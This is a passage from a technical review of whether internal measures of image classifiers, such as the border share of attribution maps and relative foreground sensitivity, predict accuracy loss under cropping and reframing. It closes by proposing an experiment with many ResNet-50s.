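These gains are real, but they don't measure how much accuracy is lost through reframing. Each comparison uses separate classifiers, one trained on whole pictures and one on crops, and the crops also show the animal in more detail. *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) partly separates the effect of cropping from the effect of added detail. For a ResNet-18 and two transformers, crops did better than whole frames at either 224 or 896 pixels. Enlarging the frame gave only modest gains, so detail alone probably doesn't explain the advantage of crops.

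In other studies, cropping had little or no benefit. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) estimated the cloudiness of water from phone pictures. A crop of the central target was slightly better than the whole image for sorting samples into two classes, but the difference could have been due to chance. The crop did worse when the pictures came from another phone. The study suggests that the whole image includes information about the lighting and the enclosure that makes predictions more stable. *Region-of-Interest Augmentation for Mammography Classification under Patient-Level Cross-Validation* (2025) sometimes replaced a whole mammogram with a crop during training. One measure of how well the classifier ranked cases rose from 0.914 to 0.918, and another fell from 0.878 to 0.874. Both changes are smaller than the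 variation between test groups.

None of these studies measures the effect of framing directly, which would require testing one fixed classifier on two photographs of each object, one framed as usual and one not, with the whole object in view in both. The nearest recent figure for changed framing comes from simulated changes and a different kind of model, one that handles both images and text. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) shifted, padded and cropped the pictures in a set of multiple-choice questions, and for about 16–17% of images, at least one version changed the model's answer. This is again a worst case over several versions of each picture, and the model was right on only 61.7% of the originals.

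Such tests also underrepresent the people most likely to take badly framed photographs. According to *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a significant portion of the photographs blind people take are low quality, but researchers often treat these images as edge cases or exclude them from analysis.

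## Whether internal measures predict robustness

Researchers need new photographs or careful edits of old ones, usually with a mask around every object, to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when a picture is reframed. A measurement inside the network could save much of that work. If the networks that rely most on the border also lose the most accuracy when the border changes, an engineer could identify a fragile network from ordinary photographs. But the internal measurement is useful only if it predicts the loss better than clean accuracy does, since engineers already know the clean accuracy.

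### What each measure observes

Neuron analyses and probes, such as the position probe, read a network's features, so they show what it encodes but not what it uses.

Attribution maps assign each location a share of a prediction. They come closer to measuring what the classifier uses, because they follow the calculation that produces the class score. However, the shares depend on the attribution method, and a location in a late feature map can contain information from anywhere in the photograph.

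Noise and masking tests change the input and record the effect on the network's output. They measure what the network uses most directly, but they aren't really internal measures, since they need only the outputs. They are also small robustness tests, so it would be less surprising if they predicted the result of a larger one. Their weakness is missingness bias, since the altered image may look unlike anything the network has seen.

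It also matters whether a measure describes an image or a network. Carter and colleagues linked small sufficient subsets to errors by comparing images within one network, so their result can't be used to rank networks by how robust they will be to cropping.

### Border share and its baseline

The simplest measure of how much a network draws on the border is the fraction of an attribution map that lies there:

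border share = Σ_border |A| / Σ_all |A|,

where A is the attribution at one position. The absolute values stop evidence for a class from cancelling evidence against it.

A border share means little without a baseline, because a thin strip around a picture covers more area than one might expect. For a strip 28 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image:

- width of the interior: 224 − 2 × 28 = 168 pixels
- interior's share of the area: (168/224)² = 56.25%
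- border's share of the area: 43.75%

A network that relied equally on every pixel would have a border share of 43.75%. A network with a share of 35% therefore relies on the border 0.8 times as much (0.35/0.4375).

The strip's width also has to match the grid of the feature map. Each position in ResNet-50's last feature map corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square, so a 28-pixel strip ends partway through the outermost ring of positions. A 32-pixel strip matches that ring exactly and has a baseline of 24/49, or 49%.

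Setpal and Liu, who trained networks with a penalty on evidence from the context, report the same kind of ratio for the context instead of the border. On Hard-ImageNet, the context supplied 68.5% of the attribution in an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. The objects fill only 14% of these pictures on average, so attribution spread evenly over the image would put about 86% in the context. Per unit of area, the object received roughly 2.8 times as much attribution as the context. After training with the penalty, the context's share was 35.9%, and the object received about 11 times as much per unit of area.

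Some attribution maps can't support such a ratio at all. Setpal and Liu prove that adding the same numbers to every class's map of contributions leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, because these depend only on differences between class scores. Suppose a picture has one border position and one central position, and the network chooses between two classes:

| | Class A: border, centre | Class B: border, centre | A's lead | Border share of A's map |
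|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 3 | 0, 1 | 3 | 25% |
| After adding 5 at the border | 6, 3 | 5, 1 | 3 | 67% |

The two networks give identical answers with identical confidence, yet one seems to rely on the border far more than the other. Subtracting class B's map from class A's removes this discrepancy. In both networks, the difference is 1 at the border and 2 in the centre, so the border share is 33%. Border shares should therefore be calculated from the difference between class maps.

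### Whether the context share tracks accuracy

Setpal and Liu also compared their loss with several other training methods, and published both the context share and the accuracy on changed backgrounds for each. Those figures make a small test of whether an attribution measure predicts robustness. GALS and EBL adjust the attribution map during training, CFA uses masks to alter the input or the features, and context masking trains on objects without their surroundings. All the networks are ResNet-50s with a 7 × 7 map:

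| Training | Waterbirds: context share | Waterbirds: accuracy | ImageNet-BG: context share | ImageNet-BG: accuracy | Spawrious: context share | Spawrious: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.1% | 41.7% | 31.8% | 74.8% | 44.8% | 81.5% |
| GALS | 36.2% | 54.5% | 29.8% | 73.8% | 28.1% | 78.7% |
| EBL | 56.0% | 51.3% | 25.4% | 74.8% | 21.4% | 81.2% |
| CFA | 17.1% | 72.7% | 32.5% | 73.9% | 43.1% | 81.8% |
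| Context masking | 22.5% | 61.7% | 32.9% | 72.9% | 48.1% | 78.5% |
| Penalty on context | 12.9% | 73.3% | 14.9% | 75.8% | 14.9% | 87.5% |

The rank correlation between low context share and high accuracy is 0.94 on Waterbirds, 0.71 on ImageNet-BG and 0.54 on Spawrious. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. With only six methods, the correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so only the Waterbirds result is significant.

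The last row makes the measure look more predictive than it otherwise would, because that method directly lowers the context share in training. Without that row, the correlations fall to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The Spawrious result is especially uncertain. CFA's score there, including its margin of error, is identical to its score in another Spawrious setting, so one of the two may be a misprint.

The Hard-ImageNet results are a clearer warning against using context share to predict robustness. EBL and CFA had almost the same context share, 57.2%, compared with 68.5% for ordinary training. When grey covered the object, the EBL network still named the right class for 77.6% of pictures, the CFA network for 82.1% and the ordinary one for 82.4%. CFA therefore lowered the context share by 11 points with almost no effect on this accuracy. With a finer 14 × 14 map, CFA lowered the share by 19 points but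 again did not reduce the accuracy.

One possible reason is that CFA changed where the evidence appears in the last map but not which pixels it comes from. A share calculated from the last map would miss any background effect that had already moved away from its original location, as many did in *Inference Dynamics*.

### Relative foreground sensitivity

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, avoid attribution maps altogether. They add random noise either to the object or to the background and compare the damage. Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the mean of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity, or RFS, is

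RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)).

RFS is the gap between a network's accuracy with noise on the background and its accuracy with noise on the object, divided by the largest gap possible for a network with the same mean accuracy. It runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean that noise on the object does more harm. For example, a network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise has a mean of 70%. The gap is 20 points and the largest possible gap is 60, so RFS is 0.33. Accuracies of 95% and 85% give only a 10-point gap, but with a mean of 90% the largest possible gap is 20, so RFS is 0.5.

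Their pictures come from RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes with a hand-drawn mask for each object. They froze each network, trained a new last layer for the ten classes, and tested it at seven noise strengths, ten times each. Every network exceeded 90% accuracy on clean pictures, which limits the effect of differences in general ability on the comparison.

Most networks were more sensitive to the object than to the background. Adversarial training, which aims to make networks robust by training them on images altered to fool them, lowered RFS in ResNets, making them relatively more dependent on the background. Ships and birds had low RFS across networks, and noise on the background often did more damage than noise on the object.

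Moayeri and colleagues add that saliency maps, a type of attribution map, do not reveal all the trends that the noise test does. Setpal and Liu's results on Hard-ImageNet are consistent with this. At the weaker of two noise levels, RFS was −0.21 for ordinary training, −0.20 for CFA and −0.11 for EBL. These scores agree with the grey-object test but not with the context shares, which were equal for CFA and EBL.

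That agreement is limited evidence for internal measures, because RFS is calculated from the network's outputs. Both tests damage part of an image and count correct answers. RFS can also combine two effects of background noise. The noise may hide useful scenery, or it may produce activity that spreads through the convolutions into the object's features. This spread could reduce accuracy even in a network that ignored scenery entirely.

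Researchers could adapt the formula to the border by adding noise to the strip in one test and to the centre in the other. The two areas should be equal, since more noisy pixels generally do more harm. For the 28-pixel strip, the matching central square is 148 pixels wide.

### Neurons that respond to background patches

*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing what is inside a network with how much the network depends on context. The researchers started from the earlier patch tests on farm and plant photographs and looked for neurons whose response to such patches follows a visual property that a person could name. A neuron here is one channel of a feature map, averaged over its positions.

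The procedure for each layer was:

1. Choose 50 neurons whose responses vary a lot between patches and rise or fall with the network's confidence.
2. Describe every patch with standard measurements of texture, edges, shapes and brightness.
3. Collect the patches that excite a neuron strongly (at least 80% of its maximum) and weakly (above zero but no more than 20%).
4. Have a program search for a logical rule that separates the two groups, such as "edge strength lies in this range". This step is called concept induction.
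5. Test the rule on the 30% of patches held back for this purpose.

A rule passed if the neuron responded more strongly to patches that fit the rule than to patches that did not, and the difference was significant at the 5% level and at least medium in size. Cliff's delta measures this size as the probability that a fitting patch gets the stronger response minus the probability that it gets the weaker one. The threshold was 0.33, so, ignoring ties, the fitting patch had to get the stronger response in at least about two-thirds of comparisons.

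Dalal and colleagues tested 48,013 pairs, each combining a neuron with a family of measurements, and 27.4% passed. The average pass rate fell with depth, from 40.2% in middle layers to 26.9% further on and 12.0% in deep layers. It differed little between patch locations, ranging from 24.1% for the bottom-right corner to 29.5% for the top-right, with the centre in between. It varied far more between datasets.

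The decline with depth is partly a product of the study's design. Dalal and colleagues asked a language model which measurements to try at each depth, so they tested the families with the highest pass rates, edge statistics and Gabor filters (detectors of fine stripes), only in middle layers. Tamura texture, which measures qualities such as coarseness, allows a fairer comparison because they tested it at all three depths. Its pass rate fell from 55.2% to 33.6%, a much smaller drop than the overall one.

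Even a real decline wouldn't show that deep layers use context less, because deep neurons may respond to combinations of properties that simple texture measurements can't describe.

The comparison with measured context bias is the part that bears on prediction. Dalal and colleagues set the pass rates for five datasets beside the accuracy above chance from the patch tests and found no match. Their counts also give the share of pairs that were significant before the effect-size test:

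| Dataset | Patch accuracy above chance | Significant pairs | Pairs that passed both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 points | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 points | 38.9% | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 points | 53.7% | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 points | 54.8% | 40.5% |
| Oxford-102 | 0.7 points | 47.4% | 28.0% |

The rank correlation between the first and last columns is −0.1. Dalal and colleagues conclude that dependence on context and the presence of neurons with nameable properties are different aspects of a network.

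That may be right, but neither column ranks the datasets reliably. Cassava has the lowest final pass rate but the second-highest share of significant pairs. The share of significant pairs that also passed the effect-size test falls with each increase in dataset size, from nearly all of them on WeedCrop (about 2,800 images) to 36% on Cassava (about 21,400). Larger test sets could produce this pattern simply by making weaker effects significant. The other column is affected by class frequencies, which inflated the margin on WeedCrop in particular.

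Five datasets are also very few, and Dalal and colleagues did not change anything inside the networks to test whether the neurons affect the answer. Their work is therefore weak evidence that this internal measure does not track dependence on context. It provides no evidence either way about framing, because they did not test robustness to cropping.

### Biases as predictors of generalisation

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, used a stronger design for a related question. They took 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how researchers had trained them and measured three kinds of bias:

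- Shape bias comes from pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. It is the share of correct answers that follow the shape. People score about 0.96 and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.21.
- Frequency bias is accuracy on images that keep only coarse or only fine detail, divided by accuracy on the full images.
- The critical band is the range of detail, from coarse to fine, in which added noise stops the network from recognising objects.

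They then correlated each bias with accuracy on ordinary test sets, on distorted or unusually difficult photographs, on drawings and other renditions, and under deliberate attacks. No bias predicted accuracy on all of these. Shape bias, which many researchers had hoped would make networks more robust, had a strong negative correlation with ordinary accuracy. Networks that responded to fine detail tended to do better on everything except attacks, but the gains levelled off. Even the network with the strongest bias towards fine detail recognised only 9% of images from fine detail alone. The centre of the critical band didn't correlate with accuracy on any of the tests.

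The relations are loose, since networks with nearly the same shape bias can differ in robustness. The network with the strongest texture bias had a shape bias of 0.13 and was 10.4 points less accurate on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A than the best network, which had a shape bias of 0.17.

Two of Gavrikov and Keuper's explanations for the stronger correlations in earlier studies also apply to border measures. Many of those studies compared different architectures, and many correlations vanished when Gavrikov and Keuper kept the architecture fixed. Others looked at one type of training, usually adversarial, where the trend often differs from that in other networks and sometimes reverses. Measuring border share in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a few newer networks would repeat the problem of comparing different architectures, since those networks differ in padding, strides and receptive field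 as well as in robustness.

None of the three biases concerns where things are in the picture, so the study doesn't rule out a spatial measure that predicts accuracy after reframing. It does suggest that a single number is unlikely to predict robustness in general. A border measure is more likely to work if it is used only to predict drops in accuracy from changes at the border.

### Explanations and unknown cues

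Engineers who check a network with an attribution map usually don't know what might be wrong with it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in that situation by building networks whose faults they knew.

Researchers added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class in collections of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network did not assign to that class and counted how many switched to the class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% of these images switched and normal if fewer than 10% did.

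With both types of network, they could check whether each explanation method points to the cue when a spurious network is given an image containing it. They could also check whether the two networks' explanations differ enough to raise suspicion on images without the cue, and whether the method wrongly attributes a normal network's output to the cue, which that network doesn't use.

Attribution maps found the tag and the stripes when the images contained them and the researchers knew what to look for. They worked less well for the blurred background. When the images didn't contain the cue, no method reliably distinguished networks that relied on it from normal ones. Attribution maps also highlighted cues in networks that didn't depend on them.

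Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to decide, based on explanations, whether they would recommend a network for use. No explanation method helped participants detect the faulty networks if they hadn't been told about possible cues. Among those who had been told, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.

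Later work was somewhat more positive. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues and concludes that some may be effective.

Border share has one advantage here, because the engineer already suspects the border and only has to calculate a number, not notice the border in a heat map. But false alarms are a serious problem. A network that doesn't depend on the border could still have a high border share, and ordinary photographs alone wouldn't reveal the mistake. A background blur also resembles many real framing cues more than a hospital tag does, because it is spread out and inconspicuous.

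### A case where spatial tuning and robustness changed together

Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, changed the spatial organisation of small networks and found that robustness changed too. They arranged 121 units of a late layer in an 11 × 11 grid, as a rough imitation of the brain's surface. One training method encouraged neighbouring units to have similar incoming weights, and another encouraged similar responses. They trained ten networks for each setting on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

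When Truong and Hasson added noise to the last layer's weights, the similar-weights networks did better than both the similar-responses networks and ordinary ones. On digits, they lost 5–10% of their accuracy, compared with 10–20% for the similar-responses networks. Their advantage was less clear for noisy images. On CIFAR-10, they beat the similar-responses networks only when the noise was strong, and they matched or beat ordinary networks only with the strongest constraint.

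The networks' spatial tuning had also changed. Truong and Hasson showed each network rings of increasing size and recorded its units' responses. Networks with similar weights had more units than usual that preferred large rings on the digits, and fewer that preferred the centre on CIFAR-10. Networks with similar responses had more units that preferred the centre on the digits. These results do not establish that responding more to the periphery makes networks robust.

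The experiment can't show that one change caused the other, because the constraint on the weights could have caused both separately. The grid arranges units, not positions in the picture, so tidier organisation in the grid isn't evidence of how the network treats the border. The rings may also confound position with brightness. The grid units receive averages over whole feature maps, and a larger ring of the same width contains more bright pixels, so a unit that responds to the amount of white in the picture would seem to prefer the periphery. The experiment added noise to the whole picture or to the weights, and didn't test cropping or translation.

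To show that spatial tuning itself matters, researchers would have to change it while leaving the weights' similarity alone.

### Clean accuracy as a confound

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a strong correlation between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy under many kinds of changed conditions, including new versions of ImageNet, satellite images and camera-trap pictures. The correlation held across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training, though it was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 and for one collection of tissue images. Gavrikov and Keuper saw the same pattern with a fixed architecture, with ImageNet accuracy having an average correlation of 0.79 with most of their other tests.

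Any internal measure that improves with general ability will therefore seem to predict robustness. Suppose that, across a set of networks, border share has a correlation of −0.6 with accuracy on cropped pictures. Suppose also that border share has a correlation of −0.7 with clean accuracy, and that clean accuracy has one of 0.9 with cropped accuracy. The partial correlation, which removes what clean accuracy explains, is

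(−0.6 − (−0.7 × 0.9)) / √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.9²)) = 0.03 / 0.31 ≈ 0.1.

A correlation that looked useful has disappeared. Border share was only a roundabout way of measuring clean accuracy.

Using the drop in accuracy as the outcome doesn't solve this. Suppose the networks lie on the line

cropped accuracy = 1.2 × clean accuracy − 26.

A network with 70% clean accuracy then scores 58% on crops, and one with 80% scores 70%. The second has the smaller drop, 10 points instead of 12, but it is exactly as robust as its clean accuracy predicts. Dividing by clean accuracy, as Truong and Hasson do for their noise tests, has the same weakness. It is better to fit the line and test whether border share predicts how far each network lies above or below it.

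Higher accuracy in familiar surroundings can also go with lower accuracy in unfamiliar ones. On Waterbirds, Setpal and Liu's ordinary network had the highest accuracy in familiar surroundings (98.7%) and the lowest in unfamiliar ones (41.7%). Using the background raises accuracy on the ordinary Waterbirds test. Researchers therefore have to measure the relation for the shift they care about, rather than assume it from another shift.

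### The problem of few networks

Training and testing networks is expensive, so many comparisons include fewer than ten. With n networks, a correlation reaches the 5% level if it exceeds

r = t / √(n − 2 + t²),

where t is the threshold from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. With eight networks, t is 2.447 and r is 0.71. The threshold falls slowly as the number of networks grows:

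| Networks | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.44 |
| 48 | 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.71 means that the measure accounts for half of the variation in robustness, which is a lot to expect from a measure like border share. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of eight networks would find a correlation of at least 0.71 only about 15% of the time. If only those studies were published, the published figures would be far too high. Detecting a true correlation of 0.4 with 80% probability takes about 47 networks.

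Trying many versions of a measure makes false discoveries likely. Five border widths at four depths give 20 correlations. If there were no real correlations and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The borders overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but a researcher should still choose the width and the layer before looking at the results.

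The networks should also differ in more than their random starting weights, because comparing ten runs of one training recipe mostly shows how much chance affects that recipe.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

Dalal and colleagues measured neurons but not cropping. Gavrikov and Keuper measured robustness in many networks but no spatial bias, and Setpal and Liu changed backgrounds but not framing. None of them correlated a network's use of the border with its accuracy on cropped pictures. An experiment that did so could combine parts of all three:

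1. Train at least 50 ResNet-50s on the same photographs with the same padding. Vary the range of random crops, the augmentation and the loss.
2. Choose about 10,000 test photographs in which the whole object lies within the central 160 × 160 pixels of the 224-pixel input. At an accuracy of 70%, sampling error would be about half a point.
3. On the unchanged photographs, calculate each network's border share for the outermost 32 pixels, its position-probe score, and the effect of noise in the border compared with noise in a central area of equal size.
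4. Test the networks on the central 160 × 160 pixels alone, without enlarging them, so that the object keeps its size and detail.
5. Move the 224-pixel window across the original, larger photograph so that the object sits near an edge, with real scenery filling the rest.
6. Using half the networks, fit accuracy in steps 4 and 5 from clean accuracy, with and without each measure from step 3. Then check which fit better predicts the other half.

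The smaller input in step 4 produces a 5 × 5 final map instead of 7 × 7, and that alone might reduce a network's accuracy. A further test could keep the input at full size and replace the outer 32 pixels with those of another photograph, either from the same class or from a different one. Both versions have a seam, so the difference in accuracy between them would mostly reflect evidence in the border. Xiao and colleagues used the same logic in their mixed backgrounds.

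To check the measures, the researchers could train a few extra networks, some of them on pictures with a class-specific tag at the edge, following Adebayo and colleagues. If the border share didn't rise in those networks on pictures containing the tag, it would be useless for detecting subtler cues. It would be giving false alarms if it was equally high in networks trained without the tag.

Even a successful prediction would not show that using the border causes the loss of accuracy. To test for a causal effect, the researchers could train some networks further with a context penalty like Setpal and Liu's, applied to the 24 outermost positions of the last map. Control networks would get the same penalty on 24 positions chosen at random for each picture. If using the border does cause the loss, the first group should lose less accuracy on crops than control networks with the same clean accuracy.

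The noise test from step 3 would help interpret a failure. If the penalty lowered border share but noise in the border did as much harm as before, the network would have moved the evidence elsewhere in the map, as may have happened with CFA on Hard-ImageNet. If border share and the harm from noise both fell but the loss on crops stayed the same, the border would not be what makes these networks fragile. If the noise test predicted the loss, and border share and the probe did not improve the prediction, engineers would do better to test a network's outputs than to rely on internal measures.
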